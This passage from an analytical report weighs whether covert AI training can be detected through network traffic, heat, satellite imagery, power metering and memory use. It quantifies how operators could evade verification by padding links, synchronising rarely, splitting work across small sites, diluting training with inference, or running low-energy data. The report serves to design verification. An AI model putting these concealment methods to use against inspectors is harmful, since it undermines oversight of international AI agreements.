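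Developers have commercial reasons to spread training over several sites. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports that Microsoft had signed deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centres by fibre, and that Google trained its first Gemini model at several sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* concludes that a 10-gigawatt run across 23 sites, linked by 4,800 km of fibre, is technically feasible. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* finds that training runs by groups that pool computers over the internet are growing about 20-fold a year, but concludes that these groups are unlikely to gather as much computing power as the leading companies this decade.

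Rare synchronisation is so far the cheapest way to reshape a traffic signature, and developers would adopt it even if they had nothing to hide. But it changes only the traffic between learners. Within each learner the chips still train synchronously, so a verifier who can measure traffic between the servers of a declared site should still see gradients at every step. Each learner's power draw also has its own rhythm, though learners in the same building would no longer be in step.

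### Padding the links

An operator could also hide traffic by padding it. The simplest form is constant-rate padding, in which a link sends the same amount of data every second and fills any gaps with meaningless data. An observer of the encrypted link then sees no bursts and cannot tell how much of the data is real. The cost depends on how uneven the real traffic is:

$$\frac{\text{data sent}}{\text{real data}} = \frac{R}{\bar r}$$

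where R is the constant rate and r̄ the average rate of the real traffic. If the chips exchange gradients at full speed for two seconds out of every ten, a link padded to that speed has to carry five times as much data. The extra data would fill time when the link was idle anyway, so it might slow the training very little. But it would use electricity, and sending it could interfere with the chips' memory.

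The operator would need less padding if it spread the real traffic out first. DiLoCo's developers have already done much of this to reduce the peak load on their networks. An earlier version formed its fragments from whole layers, so a model with few layers sent nothing at some steps and a lot at others. The Google team instead packs smaller parts of the model into fragments of similar size. In a test on a 2-billion-weight model, this had no consistent effect on quality. Switching from whole layers to balanced fragments lowered the average text score from 55.3 to 54.4 but raised the image score from 35.5 to 37.6.

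One irregularity remains because the model's embedding layer, which turns tokens into lists of numbers, forms a much larger fragment than the others. The link therefore carries a bigger transfer once every 24 steps, which a verifier could look for. The researchers tried splitting the embedding layer and got competitive results, but they did not adopt this because it made the system more complicated.

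They measured bandwidth and model quality, but not whether an observer could still recognise the training. The closest evidence comes from web browsing, where attackers identify encrypted websites by the size, direction and timing of packets. *FLINT* notes that these attacks still work against various defences. Partial padding that adds little traffic might therefore not be enough for training either, although a training run repeats the same exchange for weeks, unlike the short, varied visits of web browsing.

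Padding is also easy to justify on links to customers, because it protects them from attackers trying to guess what they are discussing. That justification is weaker for links between servers. At a site declared for inference, a verifier could fairly ask why those links were carrying 100 GB of encrypted data every second.

Even with constant-rate padding, the verifier knows that the real traffic cannot exceed the constant rate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a proposal that also relies on a traffic limit, without requiring the verifier to recognise training. Chips would have fast links only within a small group, called a pod. Links between pods would be fast enough to pass tokens in and out for inference but too slow for joint training. The goal is to make a large training run take, for example, 100 times as long.

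Synchronising less often weakens that limit. In the two-site example, a step takes ten seconds, and a 1.6 Gbit/s link would take about 1,000 seconds to send 200 GB. Synchronising at every step over that link would therefore make the run about 100 times slower. If the sites synchronised every 500 steps, they would compute for 5,000 seconds and then send data for 1,000, so the run would take only 20 per cent longer, or less if they kept computing while sending.

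Small pods would make this harder. According to the proposal, pods of about a hundred chips may be enough to restrict training, and a run on 10,000 chips would then need about a hundred learners. The Google team tested no more than 16, so the effect of a hundred on quality is unclear. A verifier could also lower the limit, but a low enough limit would slow lawful inference.

### Why heat loses the cadence

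Heat takes longer to leave a building than electricity takes to enter it. Cooling water, metal and air absorb short changes in power, and their temperature follows the average over minutes. Suppose 100,000 chips each drop from 700 W to 100 W for a fifth of a second while they exchange gradients. During that time they give off 12 megajoules less heat. If the cooling loop holds 500 tonnes of water, the average temperature of the water falls by

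$$\Delta T = \frac{12 \times 10^{6}}{500{,}000 \times 4{,}186} \approx 0.006\ ^\circ\text{C}$$

and the next burst of computing cancels the change within a second. A thermometer in the loop could show when the cluster starts up or shuts down, or that it uses less power at night. It could not follow a one-second cadence, even if the operator did nothing to hide it.

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier used temperature, but from the sensor inside each chip. Training and inference that use the same average power release the same heat, so an operator disguising one as the other does not need to change the heat output. Measured from outside, heat is mainly useful for finding a site and estimating its size.

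### What satellites can see

Thermal satellites measure surface temperature rather than total heat output. *Satellite-derived Land Surface Temperatures Strongly Mischaracterise Urban Heat Hazard* (2025) describes the data they produce as a bulk measure of the radiative temperature of the surfaces in view. A dark roof in the sun can look hot even when nothing is running beneath it. A data centre can release most of its heat by warming air or evaporating water, which may barely warm the roof.

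The images are also coarse. The thermal sensors on Landsat 8, an American satellite, have a resolution of 100 m, according to *The use of spectral indices in environmental monitoring of smouldering coal-waste dumps* (2026), so one pixel covers 10,000 m². Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a 10-megawatt data centre, with about 10,000 H100 chips, would fit into about 2,000 m². If its roof were 10 °C warmer than its surroundings, the pixel would be only about 2 °C warmer, and less if the building straddled two pixels. Snow and frost would make such a site stand out more, and the coal-waste study used images from freezing weather to estimate temperatures.

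Landsat 9 passes over the same place every 16 days, according to *Optimizing Urban Critical Green Space Development Using Machine Learning* (2025). It would therefore see a 100-day training run about six times at most, and fewer if clouds got in the way. The MODIS sensors provide temperatures about once a day, but their pixels can be 1,000 m across, and the same warm roof would raise the average temperature of a pixel that size by 0.02 °C. Other satellites may have sharper thermal sensors, but even a perfect thermal image could not distinguish training from inference.

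Cooling equipment is easier to recognise in ordinary images. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how it changes with the power of the site. A 10-megawatt data centre typically has large water-cooled chillers or rows of cooling towers. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 m² have a cooling tower, but only 3 per cent of smaller ones do, so a row of towers beside a 2,000 m² building is suspicious. A one-megawatt site can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels, and a 100-kilowatt site fits into a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

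Koopmanschap and Barten cite a classifier by Joshua Clymer that searched satellite images for data centres. In its test, it found all those above 10 megawatts and missed four sites with capacities from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Such a test can show that the equipment is visible, but not what the chips are doing. Even a confirmed load of 10 megawatts may have nothing to do with AI. Koopmanschap and Barten mention 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, some as large as 500 megawatts, as well as smelters, paper mills and chemical plants that also run around the clock.

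### Hiding the heat

To hide a whole site, an operator can try to make its cooling less conspicuous. Baker and colleagues consider an underwater data centre, which satellites would struggle to see, but note that few companies have experience of building one, so the operator would risk a leak from the contractor. An underground site, or one disguised as another kind of facility, would need less specialised help but would still cost more and involve more people than an ordinary data centre. Baker and colleagues don't give a price for any of these options.

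Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding 100,000 H100s in one place would be difficult, but they do not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 if the operator makes a deliberate effort. They say active concealment needs more research. The supply of chips sets a rough limit on how many could be hidden. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips produced worldwide to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million would remain unaccounted for after further tracing.

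If sites synchronised only rarely, the operator would have less need to hide one large site. Sixteen sites with 6,000 chips each would have 96,000 chips in total, and each site would use about 6 megawatts, less than satellites can reliably detect. On the same schedule as the two-site example, training traffic would average about 0.6 Gbit/s per site. The operator would still have to obtain all the chips, keep the staff of sixteen sites quiet, and accept whatever loss of quality comes with using 16 learners at that scale.

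## Does training leave any trace that no schedule can remove?

The signatures covered so far depend on how operators arrange the work. They can vary the timing, fill the dips in power or exchange gradients less often, usually with some loss of efficiency. A signature that no schedule can remove would have to come from the computation itself. Training computes gradients in a backward pass, applies them in an optimizer update, keeps extra numbers in memory for both, and uses energy throughout.

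| Trace | Can training do without it? | Can it happen elsewhere? | Can the operator spread it thinner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward pass | Only with far less efficient methods | Yes, on a minority of the chips in reinforcement learning | Yes, by mixing in inference |
| Optimizer update | No | Yes, on the server's ordinary processors | Yes, with larger batches or LoRA |
| Memory for gradients and optimizer | Mostly no | Partly, in the server's own memory | Yes, over more chips |
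| Energy | No | Yes, at another site | Yes, over a longer time |

### The backward pass

A layer of a model multiplies its inputs X by its weights W to produce outputs Y. In the backward pass, the chip starts from the gradient of the loss L with respect to Y and computes

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = X^{\top}\frac{\partial L}{\partial Y}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial X} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial Y}\,W^{\top}$$

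The backward pass does two multiplications for each layer. One determines how the layer's weights should change, and the other produces the result passed to the layer before. Each takes about as much arithmetic as the forward multiplication, so the backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. For a model with N weights, *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) counts about 2N operations to generate a token and 6N to train on one.

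A developer could avoid the backward pass by changing all the weights slightly in a random direction and measuring how the loss responds. A detector that looks for backward passes would miss this kind of training. But each trial gives only the slope in that direction, while the gradient has as many entries as the model has weights. With billions of weights, the estimate would be extremely noisy, and the developer would need far more computing to make the same progress.

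LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, avoids the first multiplication for the frozen weights but still needs the second. By this count, it needs about two-thirds as much computation per token as full training. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) assumes at least 85 per cent. LoRA makes the optimizer update much smaller but leaves most of the forward and backward work.

### The optimizer update

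A run that computes gradients but never applies them doesn't change the model, so training can't omit the update. It can be very short, though. Adam, a widely used optimizer, keeps two running averages for every weight. Each update reads the weight, its gradient and both averages, and then writes back the weight and the averages. At four bytes per number, that is 28 bytes per weight. If a chip holds a billion weights and its memory can move 4 TB a second, the update takes

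$$\frac{28 \times 10^{9}}{4 \times 10^{12}} = 0.007 \text{ s}$$

or less than a thousandth of a ten-second iteration. Real updates take longer, because memory rarely runs at full speed. Even so, the rule that Gargiulo and Kulp designed to find a brief dip in a chip's current averages over 20 milliseconds, so it would blur a dip this short.

Operators can make updates rarer by accumulating gradients over more micro-batches, though the model learns less per token when batches are very large. They can also run the update on the server's ordinary processors. The chip then has to send its gradients to the server and receive new weights, about 4 GB in each direction every iteration in this example. A sensor on the link between chip and server could look for that traffic.

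### The memory that training fills

Training with the Adam optimizer stores four numbers for each weight, or 16 bytes at four bytes each. Inference stores only the weight, often in one or two bytes. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes Beam, an open model from the company Reflection with 501.3 billion weights. At 16 bytes per weight, training Beam takes about 8 TB, which would fill 42 of Nvidia's B200 chips, with 192 GB each. At one byte per weight, the model would fit on three chips for inference.

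Memory therefore sets a minimum number of chips that must work closely together, even in a run whose sites rarely synchronise with one another.

A verifier cannot detect this requirement from how full one chip's memory is, because inference servers use spare memory to cache intermediate results for ongoing conversations and their chips may be just as full. Rahman and Tajdari also found that a disguised run could reserve memory before needing it, which hid the growth in memory use that normally marks the start of training. In response, they gave their classifier measurements of how much memory use changes in the first 30 seconds and how soon it levels off.

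Training also saves the results of the forward pass for use in the backward pass. Engineers can discard most of them and recompute them when needed. At worst this takes one more forward pass, which adds 2N operations to the original 6N, an increase of a third.

### The energy argument and the missing token count

Rahman and Tajdari consider energy the most basic constraint. They argue that training on a given number of tokens takes three times as much energy as running inference on them, because the backward pass takes twice as much work as the forward pass. An operator can move that energy around or train less, but cannot update the weights without using it. Rahman and Tajdari also suggest, though they call the idea speculative, that energy will matter more as operators learn to defeat detection based on other features.

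The argument compares equal numbers of tokens, but a power meter doesn't count tokens. If e is the energy per operation, T the number of tokens trained on and I the number that inference processes, the energy used for computing is

$$E = 2Ne\,(I + 3T)$$

For a model with 100 billion weights at one picojoule (a trillionth of a joule) per operation, inference takes 0.2 joules per token and training takes 0.6. A meter reading of 10 megawatt-hours, or 36 billion joules, could come from 60 billion tokens of training, 180 billion tokens of inference, or 30 billion tokens of training and 90 billion of inference. A chip running at its power limit draws the same power for either job but processes only a third as many tokens when training. An operator could replace all the inference with training, leave the meter reading unchanged, and claim to have served 180 billion tokens.

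The verifier can use the meter reading to calculate the maximum amount of hidden training only if it has a reliable, independent count of the inference tokens. Suppose it confirms 120 billion tokens of inference. These account for 24 billion joules, and the remaining 12 billion joules could cover at most 20 billion tokens of training.

The verifier would also need the energy per token, which isn't always in a ratio of three to one. When a model generates text one token at a time, the chip repeatedly loads the weights and cached results from memory. *SortedRL* (2026), a paper on scheduling, notes that this traffic is the main limit on speed. Moving data also takes energy, so generating a token probably uses more than 0.2 joules.

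The version of Rahman and Tajdari's classifier intended for deployment has two stages. The first uses all the measurements to separate AI from other work. The second uses the shape and rhythm of the readings to separate training from inference. It discards the average, minimum and maximum levels of power, memory and clock speed, partly because an operator could match them.

The operator can also spread training's energy use over time. One family of disguises in their experiments mixed training with 2, 5, 10 or 20 times as much inference. If every batch had the same number of tokens, the most diluted version would devote 6 of every 46 operations to training, or 13 per cent, and the run would take almost eight times as long on the same chips. Training would use the same total energy, but the verifier would have to find it within a much larger amount of energy use.

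### How much computing can a perfect meter miss?

In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues calculate how much hidden computing an operator could add without exceeding the energy that its declared work might plausibly use. They give the verifier a meter that makes no errors and assume that the declared work really ran. They write a chip's power as

$$P(t) = r(t)\,F(t) + P_0(t)$$

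where F is the number of operations per second, r the energy per operation and P₀ the power the chip uses for everything else. The meter shows only P. A chip doing many cheap operations can draw the same power as one doing fewer expensive ones.

The researchers measured how much the energy per operation varies on A100 chips, using matrix multiplications in 60 combinations of number format, data and memory location. Changing the format changed the energy by a factor of 13.5, because multiplying 32-bit numbers takes far more energy than multiplying 8-bit ones. Changing the data changed it by a factor of 1.88. Multiplying zeros takes the least energy, because few transistors switch. Changing the memory location changed it by only 4 per cent.

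An operator could exploit this by declaring ordinary work and running it on data that takes little energy. The verifier has to allow for data that takes more, so the operator can use the difference for hidden computing. Let h be the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses. Hidden computing, as a multiple of that capacity, is then at most

$$\beta(h) = \min\left[\,h\,\frac{r_{\text{hi}} - r_{\text{lo}}}{r_{\text{cov}}} + b,\;\; (1-h)\,\gamma\,\right]$$

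The first expression is the energy limit. Declared work in 16-bit format uses between r_lo = 1.10 and r_hi = 2.19 picojoules per operation, and the least energy-intensive hidden work uses r_cov = 0.51. The term b, about 0.26, allows for uncertainty about the chip's idle power, which ranged from 60 to 101 W after an allowance for measurement error. The second expression is the time limit. Hidden work has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free, and γ is 2 because an A100 is rated to run twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers.

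The worst case for the verifier is h = 0.42, where the energy limit (0.42 × 2.14 + 0.26) and the time limit (0.58 × 2) are both 1.16.

The bound assumes that everything favours the operator at once, which may be impossible on a real chip. So the researchers also built cheating runs that used the same total energy as honest ones. These runs hid between 0.19 and 0.41 of the chip's capacity, so the true maximum lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

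The bound falls as the verifier learns or assumes more.

| What the verifier knows or assumes, with each row adding to the one above | Most hidden computing, as a multiple of the chip's capacity |
|---|---|
| Perfect meter, and the declared number format checked | 1.16 |
| Verifier reruns the declared work and knows the chip's clock speed | 0.34 |
| Hidden work resembles either of two language-model computations that the researchers measured | 0.071 |
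| Chip was in use throughout, so its idle power was not at its lowest | 0.059 |

Rerunning the work accomplishes little on its own, because an operator can change the clock speed, which also changes the voltage and the energy per operation. A verifier who doesn't know the clock speed can only establish a bound of about 1. No independent way to measure the clock speed is ready for use, though the researchers suggest that an antenna beside the rack might detect it.

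The third row has the largest effect on the bound but is the hardest to justify. In the measurements, the hidden work that used the least energy per operation was multiplying zeros, which computes nothing useful. When the researchers hid a layer of a real language model processing text, each operation took at least 2.53 picojoules, five times as much. But they measured only two configurations and don't claim that all useful work takes that much energy.

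Hidden training would probably use 16-bit numbers, because the researchers don't consider 8-bit pretraining a viable way to build a frontier model. That lowers the bound on hidden computing to 0.66 with the meter and the format check, and to 0.23 if the verifier can also rerun the work. If these fractions held for each of 100,000 A100s running at their rated speed, hidden computing could reach 10²⁶ operations in about 56 days at 0.66, or 161 days at 0.23. A US executive order in force from October 2023 until January 2025 required companies to report training runs above that size. Real training would take longer because it runs below the rated speed, and the researchers have not extended the bound to more than one chip.

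The time limit is useful even without a meter. If the verifier confirmed that declared work used 90 per cent of the chip's capacity, hidden 16-bit work could use no more than 10 per cent. But a fully occupied chip may not reach 90 per cent by this measure. In the researchers' tests, the A100 reached only 79 per cent of its rated speed on simple multiplications. Real jobs are usually slower, so an honest operator would appear to have spare capacity.

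None of these figures shows what kind of computing was hidden, because the paper deliberately covers only how much work ran and leaves its type to other methods. The paper also assumes that the declared inference ran, and an operator who didn't run it at all would violate that assumption.

### Training that consists mostly of inference

Seismologists can still use recordings of explosions from the 1960s because the physics of an explosion hasn't changed, but training methods change every few years. Most detectors in the previous sections are designed to detect pretraining or fine-tuning on fixed text, where chips repeat forward and backward passes. Developers now also use a lot of reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model generates answers (called rollouts), a program or another model scores them, and the trainer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

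Generating rollouts takes up most of the time in many RL runs. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier measurements of about 70, 85 and more than 90 per cent of each step. Its own smaller tests found 49 per cent with short answers and 58 per cent with long ones. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports that generation took 81 per cent of the median step for a Cantonese model with 8 billion weights and 87 per cent for one with 30 billion. In an earlier stage with shorter answers, updating the larger model took longer than generation.

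Generation accounts for a much smaller share of operations than of time. If the trainer learns once from every token the model generates, generation takes 2N operations per token and training takes 6N, so generation is only a quarter of the work. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) adds another 2N when a second copy of the model checks how far the weights have moved, which raises the share of forward-only work to 40 per cent. Generation's share of time is larger partly because memory traffic slows it down, and partly because the other chips may have to wait for the longest answers.

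The trainer may also learn from only some of the rollouts. If it uses one token in four, and a reward model as large as the model itself scores every answer, generation and scoring take 4N operations per generated token and training takes 1.5N. Training is then only 27 per cent of the work, even by operation count.

RL changes the pattern of power use that a building's meter records during training. In *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026), a representative step takes about 413 seconds, and the update takes only about 10 of them. This is an extreme case, because the method trains a small model to guide another model's answers, and most of each step goes to generating and judging those answers. With updates that short and far apart, about a quarter of the five-minute windows that Kimpson and colleagues' tracker examines would contain no part of an update, and the rest would contain at most 10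 seconds of one.

RL that alternates between generating rollouts and updating the weights has a slow cycle, because chips that finish their rollouts early sit idle until the longest one is complete. A verifier could look for this cycle, which would take several minutes. But developers are already removing it to save time by using asynchronous RL, in which some chips generate rollouts while others update the weights. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports using this method in every RL stage, and *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes placing training and inference on separate chips that work at the same time.

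### What remains visible

Reflection trained Beam with asynchronous RL on about 10,500 GB300 chips for four weeks, generating more than 100 million rollouts. *Beam Model Technical Report* lists up to 1,920 chips for training and 8,576 for inference, so about 18 per cent of the chips ran backward passes. A verifier who inspected one random chip would probably see inference. Inspecting 23 random chips would give about a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one training chip, if all the chips were at the inspected site.

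On a building meter, the regular tone from the trainers would be weaker than in Kimpson and colleagues' simulation, where the training run drew 90 per cent of the site's peak power. At 18 per cent, its amplitude would be about a fifth as large. The inference chips would add noise, but they serve thousands of separate requests, so their fluctuations would partly cancel. Nobody has published a test of the tracker on such a mixture, and Kimpson and colleagues didn't study asynchronous training. Rahman and Tajdari's collection doesn't cover RL either.

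Verification would be harder if the trainers were at another site. *RollArt* (2025) describes separate clusters with different chips for training and inference as a typical arrangement, and developers have good commercial reasons to use it. Beam's 1,920 trainers would draw roughly 2 to 3 megawatts before cooling, and satellites do not reliably find data centres that small. An inspector at the larger site would find 8,576 chips doing inference, as declared.

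The training site would still have to send new weights to the inference site, and that traffic is a trace that ordinary fine-tuning on one cluster doesn't leave. At one byte per weight, a full copy of Beam is about 500 GB. Sending one every ten minutes would take 6.7 Gbit/s on average, much more than the traffic between sites that synchronise rarely. A site that only serves customers needs new weights only when its operator releases a new version. A developer training this way could reduce the traffic by updating less often, but the model would then learn from answers that older versions had generated, which can make learning less reliable.

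The parties to an agreement would also have to decide whether generating rollouts counts as training. *Thomson* (2026), a report on a continually trained model, follows guidelines for the EU's AI Act and counts the computing that supports training. Its total includes 32 chips that only scored answers during each RL stage. This method relies on the operator's records. A verifier without them would have to separate rollouts from customer requests, and Gholipour and colleagues note that the same inference software handles both.

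Continual training also poses a problem for verifiers because it divides the work into small runs. The larger Thomson model took 87,842 chip-hours, less than four days on 1,000 chips, and 4.6 × 10²³ operations, less than half a per cent of 10²⁶. A verifier who waits for one long run with a steady cadence might never see one, even as the model keeps improving.

### Why frontier training may still be hard to hide

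These changes don't make pretraining disappear. Reflection pretrained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens, and about 23.4 billion of its weights are active for each token. By the 6N rule, that took

$$6 \times 23.4 \times 10^{9} \times 23.8 \times 10^{12} \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}$$

operations. If each chip sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second, pretraining would have taken about 930,000 chip-hours. The four-week RL run could have taken up to 7.1 million, of which the trainers accounted for up to 1.3 million. On these rough assumptions, both pretraining and the trainers in RL required about a million chip-hours of forward and backward passes on closely connected chips. Inference took up a much larger share of the project, but it came on top of conventional training and did not replace it.

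Rahman and Tajdari expect cost to rule out disguise at frontier scale, but they do not estimate that cost. A 100-megawatt cluster holds about $2.8 billion of racks, by the estimate in the section on power smoothing. If the racks last five years, each day of use costs about $1.5 million. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested would add 39 to about 220 days to a 100-day run, which would cost roughly $60 million to $340 million in rack time.

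A wealthy company or state might pay that, but it would also fall months behind its rivals. To finish on time despite the slowdown, it would need 39 to 220 per cent more chips, worth $1.1 billion to $6.3 billion. An operator whose chips are already under inspection may be unable to get that many without attracting attention. However, work-varying schedules can keep the chips at full speed, and the extra computing they need at frontier scale is still unknown.

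The cost of disguise deters small runs less than large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that the computing needed for dangerous capabilities may fall over time, so more operators could violate an agreement with fewer chips. If a prohibited run needed a tenth as much computing, the same disguises would cost $6 million to $34 million in rack time, and the 161 days in the example with 100,000 A100s would fall to 16. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that monitoring declared sites could still work at lower thresholds, because inspectors check every chip, but would become more expensive as the number of possible violators grew.
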